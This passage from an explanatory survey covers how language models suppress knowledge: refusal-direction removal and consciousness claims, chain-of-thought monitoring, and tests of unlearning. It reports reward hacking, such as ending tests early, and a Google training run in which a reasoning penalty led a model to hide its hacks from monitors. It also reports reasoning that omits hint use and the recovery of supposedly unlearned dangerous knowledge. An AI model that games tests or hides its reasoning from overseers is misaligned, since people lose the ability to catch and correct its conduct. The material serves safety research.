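Kim and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, tested this on three small and by now old chatbots: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion. They tried to simulate what each model would be like without safety training. They averaged its activations for 260 harmful requests and for 260 harmless ones, took the difference as the safety direction, and removed that component whenever the model ran:

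new activations = *x* − (*r* · *x*) *r*

Here *x* is the original set of activations and *r* is the safety direction, scaled to length 1. Attacks succeeded 2% to 8% of the time on the unaltered models and at least 77% of the time after the removal.

The researchers then gave the models an 18-question psychological questionnaire about how much of a mind various things have. The models answered questions such as whether a cheetah experiences emotions or the ocean has consciousness on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very much"). They also answered five questions about whether they themselves were conscious, sentient, an agent or a person, and whether they had a soul. Each model answered every question 100 times in each condition.

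Removing the safety direction raised the models' ratings of their own minds by 2.1 points on average. The increase was smallest for being a person (1.2 points) and largest for being an agent, meaning something with states like beliefs and desires (2.9 points). Ratings also rose by 2.3 points for chatbots in general, 2.1 for technology, 2.3 for natural things such as mountains and the wind, and 1.6 for animals. Ratings of humans rose by only 0.7 points, which was borderline statistically significant.

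Some of the effects depended on how the researchers asked. Scores on a question about belief in God, also on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 2.9 points when the models reasoned before answering but by only 0.4 when they answered immediately.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models' reluctance to attribute minds is an accidental result of training them against malicious use, because the harmful requests used to find the safety direction were nearly all about topics such as weapons and cyberattacks, and hardly any treated the AI as having feelings. But the researchers chose those requests themselves, and the companies that trained the models may well have taught them directly to deny being conscious. The experiment shows that refusing harmful requests and denying minds are linked inside these models, but it can't show how the link arose.

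The link seems to form after pretraining. Kim and colleagues compared Llama's base model with the finished chatbot and found that the average cosine similarity between the direction for affirming minds and the safety direction was 0.17 lower in the chatbot. They found no such shift when questions about the same robots and animals concerned physical properties, such as durability, and none in the direction for theory of mind.

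### What the theory-of-mind scores can show

If safety training had been holding back the models' theory of mind, removing the safety direction should have improved it. Scores on three tests changed by +2.4, −4.2 and +0.8 percentage points, none of them statistically significant. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can suppress claims of consciousness without harming social reasoning.

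The null result is weak evidence because the tests could have missed a fairly large effect. The first test had only 70 questions and a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data fit anything from a 5-point loss to a 10-point gain. On that test, Llama's score fell by 8.6 points while the smaller Gemma's rose by 10. These large, opposite changes are probably mostly noise, but they show that the average can't rule out much. A null result in models this small is also weak evidence about much larger ones, which may connect these abilities differently.

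A more basic problem with the method is that removing a direction from a trained model does not recreate a model that never had the training. The removal might have restored any part of the models' theory of mind that safety training had only masked, but if the training had destroyed that part, scores would have stayed low with or without the safety direction, and the result would look the same as no damage. Removing refusal can also do damage of its own. In the pruning study, it made Llama call more harmless requests harmful. A better experiment would train two copies of one model in the same way, except that only one learns to deny being conscious.

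### Steering models to say they are conscious

In a follow-up that July, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) instead made the same three models claim consciousness. They took about 3,100 short exchanges, published by another research team, in which an AI either affirms or denies being conscious. They used the difference in average activations between the two kinds of exchange as a "consciousness vector", and added a multiple of it to the activations at one layer while the model was answering.

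The table shows the average ratings for the unaltered models, the models without the safety direction and the steered models. It also gives the answers of 500 Americans who took the questionnaire in 2023.

| Rated for mind (0 to 10) | People | Unaltered models | Safety direction removed | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | not asked | 2.2 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Chatbots | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
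| Technology | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| Natural things | 2.4 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Animals | 6.3 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| Humans | not asked | 7.0 | 7.6 | 7.1 |

The unaltered models' ratings of mind closely matched people's for chatbots, technology and natural things, but were much lower for animals. Both interventions raised the ratings for animals, and Kim and colleagues describe the overall effect as restoring human beliefs.

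The rest of the table doesn't support that description. People rated animals 4.4 points above technology. The gap was 2.2 points in the unaltered models, 1.9 with the safety direction removed and 0.7 with steering. A steered model rated mountains and wind as having almost as much mind as human beings. In signal detection terms, removing the safety direction mostly lowered the models' threshold for saying that something has a mind, while steering nearly erased the distinction between things that plausibly have one and things that don't. Steered models also tended to say that vampires probably exist.

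The claim about human beliefs rests more on a separate set of 95 survey questions about religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom. For each question, the researchers compared the model's answers with those of Americans:

divergence = sum over all answers of *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is the share of people who choose an answer and *q* is the probability that the model chooses it. The divergence is 0 when the two match. Steering reduced it by 0.83 on average, and removing the safety direction by 0.31. On life after death, for example, the unaltered models leaned clearly towards "no", while the steered models leaned towards "yes", as most Americans do.

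But matching people's answers is not always an improvement. Some questions are about how often the respondent attends religious services or whether they had a bar or bat mitzvah as a child, and a model that answers these as an American would is making something up. The divergence can also fall simply because a model becomes less certain, since the measure heavily penalises giving almost no probability to an answer that many people choose.

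The follow-up also weakens the original finding about theory of mind. Removing the safety direction again made no significant difference, this time with narrower margins of error. But steering lowered the score on one of the two tests by 6.8 points from 40.5%, a highly significant drop. That test requires tracking where several characters believe an object is, and what they believe about each other's beliefs. Kim and colleagues write in their summary that the interventions did not impair theory of mind, which is true of removing the safety direction but not of steering.

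They also mention in passing that when they began the study, suppressing claims of consciousness *did* harm theory of mind in every model they examined, and that this changed as new models came out. If so, it is possible to suppress these claims without harming theory of mind, but a developer shouldn't assume that this is true of any particular model.

The experiments also do not establish that a model's claims about itself drive its other answers. Steering and removing the safety direction had similar effects, but both could work by making a model more likely to agree with unusual statements. Kim and colleagues leave the causal question to future research.

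### Would a model overlook harm to animals?

The low ratings for animals are the most troubling side effect, because a model that attributes little mind to cows might also find little wrong with hurting them. Such a model would reason about people as well as before but lose some of its ability to recognise harm to animals. For example, a moderation model with this bias might allow a video that encourages people to torment crabs.

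Neither paper tested this inference. A model can doubt that a fish has free will and still object to cruelty. The questionnaire included questions about whether fish have free will, cows have intentions and insects have minds of their own, but none about pain or whether it would be wrong to cause it.

Some indirect evidence for the worry comes from an experiment, cited by Kim and colleagues, in which models had to choose between saving a sick human and a sick chimpanzee. The models gave more weight to mental abilities than people did, and favoured the chimpanzee when its abilities were greater than the human's. If models generally reason this way, underrating animals' minds could affect their decisions.

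The shortfall also varied between models. Llama rated animals 6.2 on average, the same as people did, while the two Gemma models rated them about 3. Llama's agreement with people may be a coincidence, though, because it seems to have given everything middling ratings. It rated technology 4.8, far above the human average of 1.9. The people surveyed could also be wrong about how much mind an insect has, so their average is not a perfect standard.

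If the models do underrate animals, the evidence suggests that their capacity to rate them higher was masked rather than removed. Taking away one direction raised the animal ratings in all three models without further training, so the models could still give higher ratings. But ratings for televisions and mountains also rose, so the increase may not reflect any stored judgement about animals. To find out, researchers would have to ask the models about actual cases of cruelty and about harmless treatment of the same animals.

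Even if suppressing claims of consciousness leaves a model's other judgements unchanged, researchers who hoped to learn something by asking the model lose a possible, though never very reliable, source of evidence. The larger Gemma model rated its own consciousness at 0.0. The rating rose to 0.15 with the safety direction removed and to 6.0 with steering. None of these ratings is good evidence about whether the model is conscious, and the first is especially uninformative if the developer trained the model to give it.

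### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Losing evidence matters more when people depend on it to catch misconduct. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls this text a boon for safety researchers because they can inspect it. It is particularly useful for catching reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. For example, a coding model might end its tests early so that a faulty program appears to pass.

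In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o look for reward hacking by another model during coding tasks. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports that detection rates for the trick of ending tests early were 60% from actions alone and 95% with the reasoning as well.

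Developers might therefore be tempted to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. Google did something like this by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). They count different things, so they are easy to confuse.

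| What Google counted | Change during training |
|---|---|
| How often terms related to hacking appeared | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the finished solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Talk about hacking fell by 61%, but the solutions showed more signs of hacking than before. Someone who tracked only the talk would have thought the penalty was working. The 36.4% in the last row applies only to the hacks that occurred, not to all the model's tasks.

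As a rough calculation, suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start and the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, to 126. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% fall would have to come from the model writing less about each hack, and a smaller part from hacks it no longer mentioned at all.

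This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. Google compared it with a similar run that put no direct pressure on the reasoning, in which talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests the penalty caused the drop in talk of hacking. It is less clear that the penalty caused the rise in hacking itself, since training that rewards high scores can increase hacking on its own.

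### When the observer loses recognition

In the earlier arithmetic, *d* was the chance that a model detects a dangerous item. Here an observer, either a person or another program, is checking the model, so *d* is the chance that the observer detects a hack. An observer who notices hacks only when the reasoning mentions them would have caught 89% at the start of Google's run and 64% at the end. That is close to the fall from 0.9 to 0.6 in the earlier illustration, but it needn't involve any change in what the model can recognise.

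The model could still find and use the shortcuts, so it had kept the relevant capacity. It is harder to say whether it still represented them as cheating. It may have learned to leave out what it had previously written down, or it may have come to treat the shortcuts as ordinary solutions, in which case it would have lost some ability to recognise cheating too. Something similar may have happened in the deception training described earlier, where models that copied neutral answers stopped mentioning the user in their reasoning. Google's figures measure only what the model wrote and did, so they show that observers became less able to recognise the cheating, but not whether the model did.

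The two kinds of loss call for different responses. If a model can no longer recognise harm, the developer has to teach it again or give the job to something else. If an observer can no longer see what the model recognises, the developer can look at other evidence, such as the finished work or the model's activations. The developer can also avoid causing this second problem by not penalising what the model writes in its reasoning. Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise its models' reasoning.

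That policy has a drawback, because penalising the reasoning can reduce misconduct. According to Naru News, OpenAI found in a separate test that such a penalty made cheating less common, though the model continued to cheat and stopped writing about it. Whether the penalty is worth using depends on how much cheating goes uncaught. If a monitor's detection rate fell from 95% to 60%, it would miss 40 in every 100 cases of cheating instead of 5. The penalty would then have to cut cheating by more than seven eighths to reduce the number of missed cases.

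Leaving a model's reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it is complete. At the start of Google's run, the reasoning left out about one hack in nine. In an Anthropic experiment that Naru News describes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes changed its answer to match a hint, but on average its reasoning mentioned using the hint only a quarter of the time. Models may also be able to control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scored higher than any current model on a benchmark of this ability. The benchmark did not exist when Google released the model.

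Google could count the silent hacks because the finished solutions themselves contained signs of hacking. Many tasks leave no such signs. If a model gave slightly biased advice or quietly skipped part of a literature search, the same penalty could make the reasoning look cleaner, and the developer might have no way to tell that the conduct had not improved.

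## Tests that tell removal, masking and lost recognition apart

A count of dangerous answers can't show whether suppression has removed a model's knowledge, hidden it or damaged its ability to recognise harm. Researchers have other tests, but each can mislead on its own, and most require measurements before and after suppression.

### A model that never had the data

The most direct test is to train a second model from scratch on the same text without the unwanted material. If the suppressed model has no abilities that the second model lacks, even after attempts to restore the knowledge, the suppression has removed what the material taught it.

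Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define complete removal with an example. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949, and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning removes the fact completely, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases:

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

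Here *Y* is the correct answer, θ is the model's weights after the original training, and *U*(θ) is the weights after unlearning. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. The definition covers only facts that a model couldn't guess from its other knowledge. For example, a rough idea of history is enough to rule out a founding date a million years ago.

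Few developers can afford to train a large model a second time on filtered data, and the comparison can also mislead. If the filter misses some documents, the second model learns part of the subject, and a suppressed model that kept the same part will wrongly appear to have lost it. Testers also have to make the same attempts to elicit the knowledge from both models, because a model that refuses to answer can score the same as one that doesn't know the answer.

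The comparison takes much less compute when the facts are invented. TOFU, a common test of unlearning, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers teach these to a model that has already been trained, then try to make it forget some of them. They compare the result with a model that was never taught those facts. But facts learned after pretraining may be easier to remove than facts learned during it, and Deeb and Roger found some evidence of this.

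### Retraining on some facts and testing others

A relearning test trains the suppressed model a little further to see how fast the lost ability returns. That speed needs to be compared with the speed of a model that never had the ability, because any model learns something from training. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), speech models learned one language and then switched to another, like children adopted abroad. When retrained on the first language, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models with no earlier training on it, an advantage too small to notice without the comparison. Slow relearning is also weak evidence of removal, since some defences make a model harder to retrain without erasing anything.

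A more basic problem is that retraining may teach the model the facts whose survival it is meant to test. Deeb and Roger therefore retrained on some of the facts to be forgotten and tested on others. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They trained the model to forget all of them, divided them at random into five parts, retrained it on four parts (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth (157 questions). Because the four parts couldn't teach the model the fifth, any knowledge it showed of the fifth must have survived in the weights. The retraining only had to undo the model's general suppression of such facts.

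The researchers tried this mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Besides dates, they used general exam questions, questions on dangerous knowledge and invented birthdays. They tested three unlearning methods: RMU (the standard method described earlier), training that makes the forgotten text less likely, and training on wrong answers. The unlearning used ordinary prose, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method that suppressed only one wording would not pass. They set each method's strength so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on knowledge it was meant to keep.

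For facts from pretraining, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. Retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on the retained material to 25%.

The results were different for the invented birthdays, which the model had learned in later training. RMU again hid them, but with the other two methods the retrained model reached less than 35% of the original's accuracy. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining. If the original model knew nearly all of them, 35% is close to the score of a model that never knew them. Deeb and Roger therefore warn that tests on recently taught facts can make an unlearning method look better than it is.

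They also checked whether their test could find knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and unlearned the birthdays in the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

The test could still miss knowledge if each fact were hidden in a different place in the model, because uncovering some facts would not uncover the rest. So a low score, like any failed attempt to bring out an ability, doesn't prove that the ability is absent. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming and hacking, because practising some parts of a skill helps with the others, so testers can't divide it into independent pieces.

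### Measuring recovery

Results are easier to compare when the tester reports how much of the lost accuracy came back:

recovery = (after retraining − suppressed) / (original − suppressed)

Suppose unlearning cuts a model's score on dangerous questions from 70% to 27%, on a test where guessing gives 25%. If retraining on other facts raises the score to 62%, the model has regained 35 of the 43 points it lost, or 81%, which suggests masking. If the score rises only to 30%, the model has regained 7% of the loss, which suggests removal.

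Deeb and Roger themselves use a simpler measure, the retrained model's accuracy divided by the original's. If the original still scored 70%, this would give 89% in the first case and 43% in the second. Nearly all of the 43% comes from guessing, even though it looks like substantial recovery.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a real case much like the first. RMU had lowered a model's score on questions about dangerous biology from 64.4% to 29.9%, and training on only five examples of permitted material raised it to 62.4%. That training recovered 94% of the drop, far more than the model could have learned from five examples.

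Small recoveries are hard to interpret. Deeb and Roger put the margin of error on their scores at up to 5.5 points. In the invented example, an error of that size would change recovery by about 13 percentage points, so a measured recovery of 7% could easily be zero. The tester should also give the same retraining to a model that never knew the facts. If that model reaches 31%, as it did with the birthdays, a suppressed model's score of 30% is no evidence of hidden knowledge.

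The formula also fails when the suppressed score is below the guessing rate. In the retraining test by Yang and colleagues, scores started at zero and guessing would give 33%, so a model that had lost the facts and began to guess would show a recovery of 36%. Measuring recovery from the guessing rate instead of zero corrects this, and lowers the recovery for RMU on their Llama model from 57% to 33%.

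A middling figure like this can mean that a third of the facts survived intact or that all of them survived in weakened form. Repeating the test with more retraining might help distinguish the two cases, because recall of weakened facts should keep improving.

### When recovery misleads

Deeb and Roger's method depends on the facts being independent, which is harder to ensure than it seems. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, which was released before the TOFU dataset existed, on up to 500 questions about some of the dataset's fictitious authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly, although its training data couldn't have included anything about them. The questions must have shared patterns that made the answers easier to guess. In a relearning test, the same improvement would have looked like the return of hidden knowledge.

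Multiple-choice questions cause similar trouble, because models can do well on them with tricks such as picking the longest answer. Feng and colleagues gave an unlearned model the questions about dangerous biology, together with a prompt that software had optimised to bring out forgotten knowledge. The model scored 53.9% when it only had to choose a letter and 26.3% when it had to write the answer. The prompt probably improved the model's ability to choose between options. Feng and colleagues suggest that such a prompt may instead supply the answers, since its 100 tokens could hold about 1,500 bits of information and the correct answers would need only about 1,430. But the software had used fewer than ten of the test's roughly 1,300 questions, so the prompt could hardly have contained answers to the rest. Feng and colleagues recommend testing in several formats, which would expose an improvement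 limited to multiple choice.

The wording of the retraining text matters too. *BLUR* (2025), a set of unlearning tests, sorts retraining text by how closely its subject matches the forgotten material, and its results suggested that text on closer subjects brings back more of that material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) that some of the text collections were larger than others, so the models had received different amounts of training. When they equalised the training and compared each model's best result, most of the difference disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, even meaningless Latin filler brought back about as much as text about Harry Potter.

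Yoon and colleagues then made a model forget ten of the TOFU authors and asked it for each author's full name, given a birthplace and date of birth. They retrained it on one of two sets of questions. The first covered other details about the same authors and included examples that stated their names. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in almost the same words as the test. The second set restored more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods they tried. In one case, it restored names after only a few training steps, while the first set restored none even after many.

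The forgotten names did not appear in the second set, and a model is very unlikely to guess a full name, so the names must have survived in the weights. This recovery still points to masking. But a tester using only the first set could have concluded that the names were gone. Differences between two unlearning methods may likewise depend on which method's training text happened to resemble the test. Yoon and colleagues found that rewording the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning made the names harder to recover.

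### What a linear probe can find

A linear probe can test for knowledge without retraining the model. If a probe can still identify the correct answer after unlearning, some of the information has survived.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, warn against reading too much into either result. A successful probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies the information. A probe for hate speech might respond to swear words, for example. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels:

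selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones can probably fit almost anything, so its success is weak evidence about the model. If it scored 50% on the random labels, the 90% would be much stronger evidence.

Even a selective probe may find information the model never uses. Researchers can remove the direction the probe found and see whether the model's answers change. If the answers change, the model was probably relying on that direction, although the removal may have damaged something else. If they don't, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

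A failed probe is even weaker evidence that knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, yet clever prompts can still extract the knowledge. A fact can remain in the weights without appearing in the activations the probe reads.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant text in the prompt. This test separates models that only lack facts, like their filtered ones, from models that can't or won't work with the subject, like their circuit-broken ones. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some unlearned models avoid a forgotten subject even when the prompt contains the relevant background.

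If a model fails a question even when the text it is given contains the answer, missing facts don't fully explain the failure. The model may be suppressing the subject, or the treatment may have damaged its ability to read about it. Success is less informative, because a model can copy the answer from the text whether its own knowledge is hidden or gone. The test therefore shows more about how a safeguard would perform when someone has the right documents than about what knowledge remains in the weights.

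Testers can also ask about related facts that the model was allowed to keep. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) accounted for what a model could infer from such facts and found that current unlearning methods are often less effective than they seem. But a model can infer a removed fact from related ones, so this result doesn't by itself distinguish masking from removal.

### A test of recognition

These tests all measure knowledge, so passing or failing them doesn't show whether a model can still recognise harm. The developer has to test that separately by having the model judge examples before and after the suppression. Four tasks of increasing difficulty would cover most of what a forum moderator or a biology assistant needs.

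The easiest test of recognition is to have the model name a text's topic. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still tell medical text from other text, so passing this test shows very little about a model's finer judgement.

The next task is to tell apart similar texts on the same topic, such as a post that uses a slur and a post by someone describing how it felt to be called one. The tester should count false alarms as well as misses, as with refusals.

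The tester should then ask the model to explain what, if anything, is wrong with each text, and should include some harmless texts. Orgad and colleagues instead told the model that the text was harmful.

The hardest task is to warn without being asked. The tester might ask the model to proofread a cleaning guide that recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which produces a toxic gas. A model that only corrects the spelling has failed to protect the reader. It may still have recognised the danger, so the tester should then ask whether the advice is safe. If the model answers no, it had the knowledge but either didn't apply it while proofreading or withheld the warning. A second guide that recommends diluting bleach with water would show whether the model warns about everything.

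Refusals need separate treatment because recognition can be masked too. If a model declines to judge a post, the tester should record "no answer" and then try to get past the refusal, as Orgad and colleagues did by supplying the first words of the answer.

A model can give the wrong answer and still partly distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of a very small network, found that suppression can push an output below the level at which it shows while leaving its ranking of the inputs useful. Language models may not work the same way, but this is simple to check. If a model labels every post "harmless", the tester can measure whether it gives the word "harmful" a higher probability for the abusive posts than for the others.

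A model can also lose recognition long after the suppression appears finished. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial language with a known grammar, then trained them further on text that used only some of its rules (half of them, in one version). The models soon stopped writing with the missing rules, but when those rules appeared earlier in a text, the models could still interpret them and use them to predict what came next. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

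Halving the size of the training steps roughly doubled the time before the models stopped using the rules, but quadrupled the time before they stopped understanding them. Luo and colleagues found a similar delay in a model that had learned two languages and was then trained on only one. A developer who tests recognition immediately after suppressing an ability should therefore test it again on the version that people will use.

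### From suppression to deletion

The July 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes three levels of unlearning. At the first, behavioural suppression, the model no longer produces the unwanted material in response to ordinary prompts. At the second, representation-level attenuation, the internal traces of the material are weaker, but an attacker may still recover part of the knowledge. The third, true forgetting, requires the model to be equivalent to one trained without the data.

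The survey connects these levels to what an attacker can do. Suppression may stop someone who can only type ordinary prompts, and attenuation makes recovery harder for someone who also knows how the developer treated the model. Only true forgetting protects against someone who has the weights, and none of the method families in the survey achieves it. According to the survey, suppression is enough to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text, but not enough for dangerous knowledge.

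The first level corresponds to masking and the third to removal. The middle level is useful for cases that fit neither well, such as a recovery of 33%. But the scale doesn't measure recognition, so a model can reach the top level and be a worse moderator as a result. Longpre's models were trained from scratch on filtered text, so they meet the standard for true forgetting by definition, yet they were worse at detecting abuse.

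The first three rows of the table below show the results to expect from removal, masking and lost recognition, and the rest show what the main studies found. A dash means the study did not report the test. None of the studies reports whether a model would warn someone without being asked, and only Orgad and colleagues compare one model's judgements of harm before and after suppression.

| Outcome or study | Comparison with a never-taught model | Retraining | Linear probe | Knowledge in the prompt | Judging harm when asked | Unprompted warning |
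|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | No difference, even under pressure | Little recovery | Finds no more than in the never-taught model | Model can use it | Kept or lost | Kept or lost |
| Masking | Suppressed model does better under pressure | Large recovery | Often finds the knowledge | Model uses it or avoids the subject | Often kept, but refusals may hide it | Kept or hidden |
| Lost recognition | Depends on what happened to the knowledge | Depends on what happened to the knowledge | May find the topic but not finer differences | Model may help without noticing the harm | Fails on close pairs | Missing |
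| Jain and colleagues: toy models | Relearned faster than the never-taught model | Old skill returned | Found the old skill | — | — | — |
| O'Brien and colleagues: filtering | Trained from scratch without the data | Partial learning after 300 million tokens | — | Used it well | — | — |
| O'Brien and colleagues: circuit breaking | Regained knowledge where filtered models did not | Fast recovery, even on harmless text | — | Struggled to use it | — | — |
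| Deeb and Roger: facts from pretraining | — | At least 88% of the original's accuracy | — | — | — | — |
| Yang and colleagues: standard unlearning, Llama | — | Clear recovery with four of six methods | — | — | — | — |
| Orgad and colleagues: pruning | — | Harmful writing largely returned | — | — | Mostly kept, with more false alarms or refusals | — |
| Rathi and Radford: removing medical tokens | Trained from scratch without the data | Slower than after RMU | Found the topic, but struggled with fields within it | — | — | — |
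| Longpre and colleagues: toxicity filtering | Trained from scratch without the data | — | — | — | Slightly worse, mostly on adversarial examples | — |
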